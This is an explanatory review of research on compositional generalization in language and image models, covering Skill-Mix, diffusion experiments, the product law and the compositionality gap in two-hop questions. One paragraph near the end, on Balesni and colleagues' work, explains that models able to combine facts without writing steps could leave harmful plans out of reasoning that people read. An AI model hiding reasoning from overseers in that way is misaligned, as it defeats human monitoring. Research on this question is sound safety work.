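GPT-4 usually failed by a small margin. In its best answer to each combination, it earned an average of 88% of the skill points at k = 3 and 84% at k = 6. If it had an independent 84% chance of getting each of six skills right, it would get all six right 35% of the time, not far from the actual 29%. Most of the decline in its full-mark rate may therefore come from having more skills to get right, and only a little from the growing difficulty of combining them.

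The two harsher versions address flaws in the test. Some models named a skill instead of using it. When GPT-3.5-turbo had to show self-serving bias in a text about a duel, it wrote that "a self serving bias consumed their thoughts". The first version withholds credit for such answers, which reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's rate at k = 4 from .08 to .01. For the second version, Yu and colleagues also removed 17 common skills, each of which appeared in at least 5% of short texts from RedPajama, an open collection of training text. Every model except GPT-4 then scored .08 or less at k = 3.

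Larger models generally did better, as we would expect from the theory, but this is weak evidence for it. The three LLaMA-2 models are the only ones in the study that share their training data and methods, and none of them could reliably combine even two skills when GPT-4 did the grading. They differ only in the number of parameters, whereas the doubling rule requires the data to grow too. Training methods clearly mattered as well. Xwin-LM-70B, built on LLaMA-2, had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbot answers, but its rate at k = 3 was .22 against GPT-4's .68. Yu and colleagues suspected that developers of several open models had trained them to do well on public leaderboards at the expense of general ability.

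### Were the combinations new?

Yu and colleagues also argued that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it could correctly use combinations of skills and a topic that were not in its training data. They had no access to that data, so they used RedPajama to estimate how many of the combinations such a dataset could include.

Let p_s be the share of short texts that contain an average skill from the list, p_t the share that are about an average topic, and L the number of sentences in the collection, which stands in for the number of short texts. If skills and topics occur independently, the average number of texts that contain a particular set of k skills and a particular topic is at most

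p_s^k · p_t · L

To estimate the shares, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for skills in more than 2,000 random three-sentence texts and for topics in more than 8,000. After removing the common skills, they used the upper ends of the ranges, p_s = .0144 and p_t = .0022. They put L at 5 × 10^10.

At k = 5, the formula gives .0144^5 × .0022 × 5 × 10^10, or about .07, so the collection can contain at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% in the harshest version of the test. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the collection, the other 5%, or about 43% of its successes, must have been new. At k = 6, the formula gives .001 and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so about 99% of its successes must have been new. At k = 4, the formula gives 4.7, which means the collection could contain nearly every combination several times over. GPT-4's much higher success rate of 48% there isn't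 evidence that its combinations were new.

The margin at k = 5 is narrow. To show that more than a third of GPT-4's successes were new, Yu and colleagues needed its rate to exceed .10, which is 1.5 times the bound. It was .12. This rate also seems to rest on few answers. If Yu and colleagues left out the combinations that contained a common skill, about 39 of the original 100 would remain at k = 5, and .12 would mean about five successes. One fewer would have put GPT-4 at the threshold. At k = 6, the rate of .08 would mean only two or three successes, but the threshold is far lower.

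The bound also depends on the size of the training data. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens, but OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bound at k = 5 rises to 11% for 2 trillion tokens, and acknowledges that GPT-4 may have trained on more. By the same arithmetic, the argument at k = 5 fails completely above about 2.1 trillion tokens, while at k = 6 it would hold up to about 98 trillion.

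Another problem is that Yu and colleagues measured how often skills occur in three sentences, but the answers could have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6. If a skill's frequency grows in proportion to the length of the text, the bound becomes .29 at k = 5, well above GPT-4's rate, and .02 at k = 6, still well below it. Some of their other choices made the bound higher, and so harder for GPT-4 to exceed. They used the upper ends of their estimates, and they counted every text as if it supplied a different combination, although combinations repeat in real text.

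The assumption of independence is harder to assess. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, because checking larger sets would take too much computation. Five skills form ten pairs. If each pair occurred together 6% more often than chance, and these excesses multiplied, the bound at k = 5 would reach GPT-4's rate. At k = 6, which has fifteen pairs, reaching GPT-4's rate would take an excess of about 34% per pair. If skills tended to occur together less often than chance, the bound would be lower.

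So the case for novelty is reasonable, but it depends mostly on a few successes at k = 6 and supports only a modest conclusion. Any new set of six skills contains six sets of five and fifteen sets of four, and the training data may well include many of those sets of four on the same topic. GPT-4 may therefore have added one or two skills to a familiar combination instead of combining all six from scratch. That would still be compositional generalization, but less dramatic than the number of possible combinations might suggest.

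### Learning to combine from examples

The smaller models may have scored poorly because they lacked the capacity to combine skills, or just because they had not been trained to do so. Zhao, Kaur and three colleagues trained two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (7 billion), on examples of combined skills. Four of the five researchers had also co-written the Skill-Mix paper.

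GPT-4 wrote the examples, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those with full marks. This left 4,077 texts that used one skill, 6,277 that combined two and 3,603 that combined three. The texts that combined skills used only 53 of them, all literary or rhetorical. The other 48, from areas such as logic, common sense and theory of mind, appeared only in single-skill texts. Zhao and colleagues split the skills by category because a random split would have put closely related skills in both groups. They also reserved half of the topics for testing.

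This is much closer to the "jump" split than the original Skill-Mix is. Each model's fine-tuning data included every skill but combined only some of them. The table shows how often each model got full marks on combinations of the 48 held-out skills. GPT-4 graded the answers and gave no credit for naming a skill.

| Model and fine-tuning | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
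| LLaMA-2-13B, none | .46 | .28 | .04 | .01 | .00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, single skills | .87 | .43 | .05 | .01 | .00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, up to three skills | .96 | .78 | .37 | .09 | .02 |
| Mistral-7B, none | .85 | .48 | .08 | .01 | .01 |
| Mistral-7B, single skills | .97 | .64 | .20 | .05 | .04 |
| Mistral-7B, up to three skills | .97 | .86 | .49 | .26 | .13 |

Fine-tuning on some combinations clearly helped with others, including those at k = 4 and k = 5, although no fine-tuning text combined more than three skills. On all 101 skills together, Mistral-7B scored .54 at k = 3, not far below GPT-4's .63 under the same rule. At k = 5 it scored only .04, compared with GPT-4's .24.

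Training on single skills made LLaMA-2-13B much better at using one skill but no better at combining several. On the 53 literary and rhetorical skills, its rate at k = 1 rose from .52 to .87, while its rate at k = 2 went from .17 to .15 and at k = 3 from .02 to zero. Mistral-7B did improve at combining skills after single-skill training, perhaps because it could already combine them a little and now showed each one more clearly.

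Zhao and colleagues describe what the models learned as a "meta-skill" of combining, which resembles what Lake and Baroni's network learned from its many small languages. But part of the gain may come from learning the test's format, which requires a text to fit several skills into fewer sentences than there are skills, stay on topic and make sense. Only the combined examples, not the single-skill ones, taught the models to do this. Since a full mark requires all of these things, the rates cannot show how much of the gain came from better use of the format.

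Training on texts that combined more skills also improved scores more. After training on about 10,000 texts that used one or two skills, LLaMA-2-13B scored .17 at k = 3 and .01 at k = 4 on the full list. After training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills, it scored .30 and .11. This fits Arora and Goyal's inference that models should learn more from more demanding text, although their theory does not cover generalization to more skills than any training text requires.

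GPT-4 both wrote the examples and graded the results, so it might have given higher scores to models that had learned to write like it. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On the full list at k = 3, LLaMA-2-13B's score rose from .07 before fine-tuning to .57 afterwards with Claude as the grader, and from .02 to .33 with GPT-4. The improvement is therefore not just a result of using GPT-4 as the grader. But Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so small differences between the scores mean little.

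Zhao and colleagues also applied the novelty calculation to their own models. A model would have to exceed 11% at k = 5, with common skills excluded, to prove that some of its successes were new relative to LLaMA-2's 2 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning on examples that combined up to three skills, neither model exceeded 3%. They then added about 1,000 examples that combined four skills. LLaMA-2-13B reached 16% and Mistral-7B 23% on the literary and rhetorical skills, but only 5% and 2% on the held-out skills. The calculation therefore proves novelty only for skills that the models had practised combining.

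Training on 14,000 examples raised a small model's rate at k = 3 from .02 to .33, so a Skill-Mix score may reflect how much a model has practiced this sort of writing. Yu and colleagues kept most of their skill list secret because they had foreseen this problem. But secrecy offers only partial protection, since practice transferred to skills outside the training combinations.

### Skills as new words

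In the experiments above, fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which can damage its other abilities. *Skill Neologisms* tests whether a model can learn a new skill and combine it with others while its weights stay fixed. The method adds "words" to the model's vocabulary. Each word is a sequence of 20 vectors, and training adjusts only these until including them in a prompt makes the model good at the skill.

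The main experiments use operations on strings of digits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on seven operations, such as sorting the digits or adding 1 to each, and on combinations of up to three. They then froze the model and taught it two new operations through new words. One moves the last digit to the front, so that 472 becomes 247, and the other turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1. The training examples combined the new operation with all but one of the old ones, and the test was to combine it with the one left out.

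Accuracy averaged 72% for the digit-moving operation and 85% for the odd-even one across the choices of held-out operation. These figures depended on practice with other combinations. When the odd-even operation appeared only by itself in training, average accuracy fell to 36%, and combinations with "add 1" or "subtract 1" failed every time. With practice on combinations of up to three operations, accuracy on those two pairs was 88% and 86%. As with Zhao and colleagues' models, training on a skill by itself did not reliably teach the model to combine it with others.

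For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. It did almost perfectly on combinations from the training data but worst on held-out ones. It had about 2.9 million adjustable numbers, compared with 17,920 for a new word. Making the new words longer than 20 vectors also reduced accuracy on held-out combinations. A plausible explanation is that a method with little capacity has to store the operation itself, while one with more can also store how that operation interacts with each of the others it was combined with in training.

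The last experiment uses Skill-Mix again, this time to test Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two skills it was poor at, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. For each skill, GPT-5 wrote 300 examples that used it alone or with one or two others, but never with the other target skill. The researchers learned a new word for each skill separately, then put both words into the prompts for 50 questions that required both skills. The model usually managed to use the two skills together.

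For the new words, this is a clean case of a held-out combination, but the comparison with other methods is uneven. Each LoRA-trained model had learned only one of the two skills and predictably did badly on the other. No competing method could draw on separate training in both. The two skills are also closely related, since both are forms of argument with two premises and a conclusion. GPT-5 supplied both the examples and the grades.

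### Examples in the prompt

Most users cannot train a model and can only show it examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that showing a model examples of each skill often makes it worse at combining them.

They tested 12 open models on nine composite tasks, each made of two simple operations on words. In one task, an asterisk before a pair of words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after the pair means "swap the two", so the correct response to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The models had already learned about opposites and word order, but they had to infer what the symbols meant from examples in the prompt. Some examples showed a single operation and others showed both.

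Adding examples of the full combination improved accuracy, as expected, but adding examples of the single operations usually reduced it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and having more examples of an operation in the prompt made them more likely to perform that one alone. They seemed to look for examples with matching symbols and copy their operation, without recognizing that the question called for both.

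The problem remained when Liu and colleagues rewrote the combined examples to show the intermediate result. The models then produced two steps, but they could still apply the wrong operation at a step. Given "Grow Respect", one model correctly replaced each word with its opposite to get "Shrink Disrespect". It should then have only swapped the two words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow".

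Showing where each operation belonged helped. Liu and colleagues numbered the steps and rewrote each single-operation example as a combined example, with question marks in place of the missing step. Ten of the 12 models did better with this format than with either ordinary examples or ordinary written steps. Given 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination, Llama-2-70B scored 80.8% with ordinary examples, 77.6% with written steps and 87.2% with the new format. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 92.2% with ordinary written steps and 91.3% with the new format.

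This does not contradict the Skill-Mix results. A Skill-Mix prompt also contains an example of each skill, but it names the skills and tells the model to use all of them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the models had to discover that the task was a combination, and most of their errors came from failing to do so. The study did not include the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5, and the good results of Llama-3.3-70B with written steps suggest that stronger models may have less trouble.

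### Newer models

Most Skill-Mix results published since 2023 cover open models and small values of k. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports scores for DBRX, an open model with 132 billion parameters, up to k = 4. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) uses only single skills and pairs, from the literary and rhetorical categories, and replaces the secret test questions with a public set from Zhao and colleagues. None of these results shows how a frontier model of 2026 would do at k = 6 or above, where GPT-4 had much room to improve.

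The nearest substitute is Skill²-Bench, introduced in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), which Arora also co-authored. The benchmark's tasks are chains of two to ten steps, such as a maths problem whose result feeds into a schedule. Each step needs a different skill from a list of 558, and neighbouring steps come from different fields. The paper compares a model's accuracy on these chains with its accuracy on multi-step questions that need only one skill.

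The best models in the study scored slightly lower when they had to combine skills. Across five fields, including mathematics, coding and planning, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 75.0% on the single-skill questions and 70.7% on the mixed chains. GPT-5.5 fell from 72.8% to 68.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.7% to 76.3%. Smaller models mostly lost more. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 29.9% to 19.9%, and Qwen3-4B from 28.4% to 15.8%, a drop of almost half.

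These figures are not comparable with Skill-Mix scores, because a model can work through a chain one skill at a time, while a Skill-Mix answer has to use several skills within a few sentences. Some of the loss may also come from longer prompts, or from early mistakes that spoil later steps, rather than from the change of skill. However, He and colleagues found a characteristic error in later steps, where models tended to keep using the previous step's skill when the task called for a new one. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiments similarly applied the wrong operation at a step.

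He and colleagues' remedy is similar too. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to name the skill each step required before answering that step. They rewarded it for correct answers and for naming the correct sequence of skills. Its score on the benchmark rose from 34.4% to 68.4%. Part of that gain probably came from practice on chained tasks, which had also helped Zhao and colleagues' models, and it is unclear from the overall score how much the naming contributed.

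## Image generators trained on some combinations of shape, size and colour

Yu and colleagues could only estimate which combinations of skills were new to GPT-4. Researchers who train a small image generator can choose every training image, so they know which combinations are new to it. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step.

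Each training image was 28 by 28 pixels and showed one circle or triangle, which was large or small and red or blue, giving eight possible combinations. The model received three digits instead of a written prompt, one each for shape, size and colour, so errors could not come from a separate text-reading system misinterpreting the request.

The 5,000 training images showed only large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Three of the four held-out combinations (small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles) differ from some training combination in only one property, so they are at distance 1. The small blue triangle differs from every training combination in at least two properties, so it is at distance 2. The model could not write out steps, so it had to combine the properties within the network.

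After each epoch, or pass through the training data, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images of each combination and used classifiers to check the three properties. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but it made nearly everything red until about the 10th. Around the 20th epoch it could draw the distance-1 combinations in blue, and around the 40th it could suddenly draw small blue triangles. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned combinations in order of distance, those at distance 3 last.

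Distance is only a rough guide, because it treats all properties alike. Blue, triangles and small objects each appeared in one of the four training combinations, so rarity alone, the explanation Okawa and colleagues gave, does not account for the model learning blue late. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, a follow-up by Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), suggests a better explanation. The researchers varied the contrast between red and blue and the difference between large and small. The more a property changed the image, the faster the model learned to control it. Before it could draw a small blue circle, it tended to draw a small red one if size had the stronger effect, or a large blue one if colour did.

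The choice of training combinations also mattered. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues replaced the small red circles with small blue triangles, so that the only small objects in training were triangles. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct this, and further training on small circles made the model forget other combinations. But one mirror-image version of the new training set worked perfectly, and one mirror-image version of the original set produced the same error with small circles.

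### The product law

An image of a small blue triangle counts as correct only if the shape, size and colour are all right. In general, if a task needs k skills, and a model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability p^k. With four skills, this gives:

| Accuracy on each skill (p) | .50 | .60 | .70 | .80 | .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
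| Accuracy on the whole task (p⁴) | .06 | .13 | .24 | .41 | .66 |

Each column adds ten percentage points to the accuracy on single skills. The first such step raises accuracy on the whole task by only 7 points, and the last raises it by 25. With ten skills, accuracy on the whole task would go from .001 to .35. Someone who measured only complete successes might conclude that a new ability had suddenly appeared, although the skills behind it had improved at a constant rate. (The same multiplication makes errors accumulate over long chains of steps.)

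Okawa and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the sudden jumps in ability that researchers have reported in large models. In their experiment, the average accuracy on the three properties of the small blue triangle rose fairly smoothly, while the product of the three accuracies jumped. The model had learned shape and size well before colour, so the jump came when it learned colour. If accuracy is .95 on two properties and .10 on the third, the product is only .09, and further progress on the first two hardly changes it.

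They also worked out how long a model should take to learn a combination. Suppose that at each training step, a model has a fixed chance q of learning each skill it still lacks, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

If q is 5%, the model needs 14 steps for an even chance of having learned one particular skill, 24 for two, 36 for four and 49 for eight. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so a model that keeps learning should soon be able to handle many combinations. This assumes that a model can combine the skills once it has them, but the networks that failed on SCAN's "jump" split had the skills and couldn't combine them.

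The product law also assumes that errors are independent. With four skills at .90 each, accuracy on the whole task would be .90 if the errors always fell on the same images, and .60 if they never overlapped. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides data for checking this assumption on large generators. It adapts Skill-Mix to images. Each prompt requires an object and k further concepts, such as a colour, a texture or a position, and GPT-4o checks the image for each of them. The results for Qwen-Image, an open generator, come from *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026).

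| Generator | Concepts in the prompt | Average share of concepts right | Product law's prediction | Images with every concept right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 2 | .92 | .85 | .83 |
| DALL-E 3 | 8 | .71 | .06 | .08 |
| Qwen-Image | 2 | .91 | .82 | .82 |
| Qwen-Image | 5 | .82 | .37 | .38 |
| Qwen-Image | 8 | .79 | .16 | .17 |

The predictions are surprisingly close, but they don't prove independence. Differences in difficulty between prompts raise the all-correct rate, differences between concepts within a prompt lower it, and the two effects may cancel out. The law also works only if p comes from prompts of the same length. Based on its accuracy on two-concept prompts, DALL-E 3 should get all eight concepts right 51% of the time, but it did so only 8% of the time. As Wu and colleagues note, each concept becomes harder to draw as the prompt includes more of them.

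Experiments on small models show more directly where a model fails to control properties independently. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control size, position, shape and colour, then asked it for values outside the training range. When the requested size was unfamiliar, accuracy on the other three properties stayed at 100%. When the position was unfamiliar, accuracy stayed at 100% on colour but fell to 32% on shape and 79.5% on size, although the requested shapes and sizes were familiar.

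### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park and colleagues also asked whether a model that fails on a held-out combination really lacks the ability to produce it. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tried three ways of getting versions saved during training to produce small blue circles. The first was the ordinary prompt. The second strengthened the component of the model's internal state that represents a concept such as "blue". The third, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by turning a bluish grey into a stronger blue.

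Ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 training steps, but only in some of the five runs. Changing the model's internal state and overprompting each worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

The experimenters may have done part of the combining themselves by pushing the model towards blue, but the same push had no such effect before about 6,000 steps, so it could not create the ability alone. In a further test, Park and colleagues took the component that turns a prompt into an internal representation from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary prompts then started working at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The model seems to have first learned to combine size and colour, and then learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

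The gap can last much longer than 2,000 steps. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities but left out women wearing hats. After 2 million steps, the model still did not produce them from ordinary prompts, but it did when the researchers changed its internal state. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result with another method, which extracts patterns that a trained model has already learned and recombines them to guide new images. The method improved results on combinations of coloured digits and of facial features that were left out of training.

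Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, having an ability, from *performance*, using it in a particular situation. A failed test shows poor performance with the prompts the testers tried. That may be all a user needs to know, but it is weak evidence that the model could never produce the combination. The evidence is stronger if exaggerated prompts and internal changes also fail, as they did early in training. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep a harmful ability out of a model may not have to remove every relevant image, because a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept. But they measured that minimum with ordinary prompts, so a hidden ability might need fewer examples.

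A test can also mislead because of when in training it is run. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified version of the problem mathematically in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They predicted that a network may first move towards the right answer for a held-out combination, then back towards the answer for a familiar one, and recover only later. They found the same reversal when they trained a diffusion model. A single test during the reversal would make the model look worse than it had been earlier.

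Large commercial generators also do better when another model rewrites their prompts or checks their images. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image requests, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, whereas a weaker rewriting model made almost no difference. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) had a second model compare each image with the prompt and request corrections. On eight-concept ConceptMix prompts, Qwen-Image's all-correct rate was 49.6% when the system chose the best of 16 separate images, and 66.5% when it made the same number of calls but used some of them for corrections.

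These gains show that one failed prompt can understate what a whole system can do. They are weaker evidence of hidden ability in the generator, because the helper may solve part of the task. A language model that rewrites a prompt can first solve a puzzle it contains, and a critic that requests one correction at a time reduces the number of concepts the generator must handle at once.

### How many combinations training must include

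The early experiments may owe much of their success to their simplicity. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that those experiments used single objects and continuous properties. In Okawa and colleagues' images, "red" and "large" each covered a range of values, so the training data included many slightly different pairings.

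Jeong and colleagues instead used scenes with several objects and ten values for each property. Their models had about 90 million parameters and trained on up to 100,000 images. One task was to draw a sphere and a cube in given colours, another was to draw a given number of spheres in a given colour, and a third was to place a coloured sphere at a given angle from a brown one. Every value appeared in training, but the researchers held out 10% to 80% of the pairings.

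Accuracy on held-out pairings fell steeply as more pairings were held out. Larger training sets helped, but did not prevent the decline. The models did best on the colours of two objects and worst on spatial relations. Wrong colours were usually similar to the correct one and wrong numbers were usually off by one, but errors in spatial relations had no clear pattern. In a more realistic version of the experiment, with pairs of everyday objects, the models often drew only one of the two.

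Sethi and colleagues tested the effect of the number of combinations separately from the effect of the number of images. With a fixed total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, models did better on held-out pairs of shape and colour when training covered more pairs, even though each pair then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently help. The next table shows accuracy on held-out combinations for several pairs of skills, averaged over six training runs. For each pair, it lists only the skill that did worse at 25% coverage.

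| Pair of skills | Skill scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Shape and count was the only pair in which neither skill improved with coverage. Most of the images for this pair contained touching objects, which the scoring program treated as one object, so the low score partly reflects a failure to draw objects apart.

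In a separate experiment with about 15,000 images, accuracy on held-out pairs depended on how many colours each shape had appeared in. With two colours per shape, accuracy was about 40%. With four it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. Similarly, the networks tested on SCAN needed several composed "jump" commands in training before they could handle most of the others. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found that variety mattered more than quantity in models that recognize images. It proves that two combinations per value can be enough, but only if a model represents the properties in a suitably simple, linear way.

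These experiments are hard to repeat on large generators because their training data is rarely public. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 captions from LAION, a popular training collection, and found an average of 2.75 kinds of concept per caption and a maximum of six. Most eight-concept prompts are therefore probably new as whole combinations. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested a generator whose training captions were searchable. Two captions mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described a cow jumping over a candlestick, so that request was new. The same prompts were also tested on SDXL, a widely used open generator, but there was no way to check whether the request was new to that model.

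## The compositionality gap in two-step factual questions

Language models also have to combine facts they learned separately. The two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" combines the fact that John Lennon performed the song with the fact that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the unstated item that links the two facts. Each fact counts as one skill, and the combination is held out only if no training text connected the song with Ono.

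A wrong answer to such a question may just mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues distinguished this from a failure to combine facts the model knows by asking it both the whole question and each of its two parts. The *compositionality gap* is how often the model gets the whole question wrong when it gets both parts right.

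These invented counts show the calculation for two models that answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Invented counts | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 300 | 800 |
| Both parts right, whole right | 180 | 480 |
| Both parts right, whole wrong | 120 | 320 |
| At least one part wrong, whole right | 10 | 20 |
| All whole questions right | 190 | 500 |
| Compositionality gap | 120/300 = 40% | 320/800 = 40% |

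The larger model recalls many more facts and correctly answers more than twice as many two-step questions. But when it can answer both steps separately, it is no more likely than the smaller model to answer the two-step question correctly.

Some later papers use the term more loosely. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. If we subtract the percentage of whole questions answered correctly from the percentage with both parts answered correctly, the invented models have gaps of 11 and 30 percentage points. The larger model looks much worse by that measure, although the ratio is the same for both models.

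### GPT-3 and Compositional Celebrities

Press and colleagues designed Compositional Celebrities, a test set of about 8,600 questions in 17 categories, to combine common facts in unlikely ways. Each question links a celebrity's place or date of birth to another fact, as in "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" A model's training data probably includes Kahlo's birthplace and Mexico's calling code, but few texts would mention Kahlo and the code together.

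In the GPT-3 family, the gap stayed at roughly 40% from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models answered more two-step questions correctly, but their knowledge of single facts improved faster. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* as evidence that the gap persists up to 175 billion parameters. The result covers only one family of models, answering without writing out intermediate steps, so it does not show that scale can never help.

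Accuracy also varied widely between categories. One version of the largest GPT-3 model correctly answered 45.4% of the two-step questions overall. It got 84.6% right when asked for the internet domain of a celebrity's birthplace, but only 1.2% when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a celebrity was born, even though it correctly answered about 80% of the single-fact questions in that category.

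The model also did better on whole questions when it was more confident in the single facts. When it was almost certain of both facts, it answered about 81% of the whole questions correctly. When it was least certain of one of them, it answered about 43% correctly, even though it had got both parts right. A model can therefore answer a part correctly without knowing the fact well enough to use it in a longer question.

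### Self-ask prompting

Press and colleagues narrowed the gap with *self-ask* prompting. The prompt includes a few worked examples in which a question is followed by simpler questions and their answers, then the final answer, and the model imitates this format. For the Kahlo question, it would write a follow-up question about where Kahlo was born, answer "Mexico", then write and answer another about Mexico's calling code. The bridge entity is already in the text when the model reaches the second question, so it only has to recall one fact at a time.

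Self-ask is a form of chain of thought that marks where each sub-question begins and ends, so an outside program can send the sub-questions to a search engine and insert the results. On Compositional Celebrities, self-ask narrowed the gap and closed it for some models.

Press and colleagues also wrote Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions that a popular search engine answered incorrectly. The large GPT-3 model got 17.6% right when it answered directly, 46.4% with ordinary chain of thought and 57.6% with self-ask. Adding a search engine to self-ask raised its score to only 60%, so most of the wrong direct answers were not due to a lack of knowledge. Self-ask got 14 more questions right than ordinary chain of thought, so most of the improvement over direct answering came from writing out steps at all.

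### Right answers from shortcuts

A low gap doesn't prove that a model combines facts. Later work on this problem includes the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so plenty of text mentions her together with the United States, and a model could give the right answer without using the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

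Such shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. They may also make it appear to shrink as models grow, since a larger model can memorize more associations between the first and last items.

To exclude such shortcuts, Sohee Yang and colleagues built a test set called SOCRATES in 2024. They chose kinds of facts whose first and last items rarely occur together. They then removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared in the same training text, and questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of a name. About 7,000 questions remained. The procedure can't guarantee that every combination was new to a commercial model, but it excludes the most obvious shortcuts.

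When the models knew both facts, the best models answered about 80% of questions correctly without written steps if the bridge was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. By Press and colleagues' definition, these results are compositionality gaps of about 20% and 95%. With written steps, the models did far better and the type of bridge mattered much less, so they could evidently use a year once they had written it down.

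The GPT-3 results had the same pattern. The birthplace questions, which mostly use a country as the bridge, were easy, and the questions about Nobel winners, which use a year, were nearly impossible. One explanation is that text about a person often indicates their country but seldom their year of birth, so a model can retrieve the country as soon as it reads the name. Yang and colleagues found that the bridge entity was detectable inside the network more often for the kinds of questions that models answered well. But this explanation is incomplete, since studies summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity that earlier layers have correctly retrieved.

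Any average gap is hard to interpret because the results differ so much between country and year questions. Latent reasoning would look nearly solved on a test set made mostly of country questions and almost absent on one made mostly of year questions.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, measured how accurately frontier models answered two-hop questions about real people, places and works, with and without writing out the steps. The models did better with written steps, but the difference seemed smaller for larger models. This is more encouraging than the GPT-3 result, although the two results use different measures.

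The comparison excluded some shortcuts, but Balesni and colleagues warn that the models may still have memorized answers to two-hop questions from their pretraining text. A larger model would probably have memorized more of these answers, so the gap may have narrowed because of better latent reasoning, more memorization or both. To rule out memorization, the researchers used invented facts, and the results depended heavily on how the models had learned those facts.

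Their interest in the subject came from AI safety. If models have to write down a step to combine even two facts, a person who reads those steps has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. If models can combine facts without writing the steps down, the written reasoning may leave out something important.

### When a model knows both parts

Unlike shortcuts, which make the gap look too small, unreliable knowledge can make it look too large. A model may answer "When was the telephone invented?" correctly once and give a different date when someone rewords the question. The standard calculation would count this fact as known and treat any error on a two-step question that uses it as a failure to combine facts.

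Yu, Xing and colleagues therefore added a stricter condition. They counted a wrong answer to the whole question as a failure of composition only if the model had answered every paraphrase of each fact question consistently and correctly, and had then answered each sub-question correctly by itself. They applied this to 390 questions about dates and the order of events, using open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

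The stricter condition excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that the standard method would have accepted, but it lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge, though common, explained only a small part of the gap.

The simplest questions asked which of two events came first. Three of the models had similar knowledge of single facts, with 88% to 90% stable answers, but very different failure rates on these comparisons:

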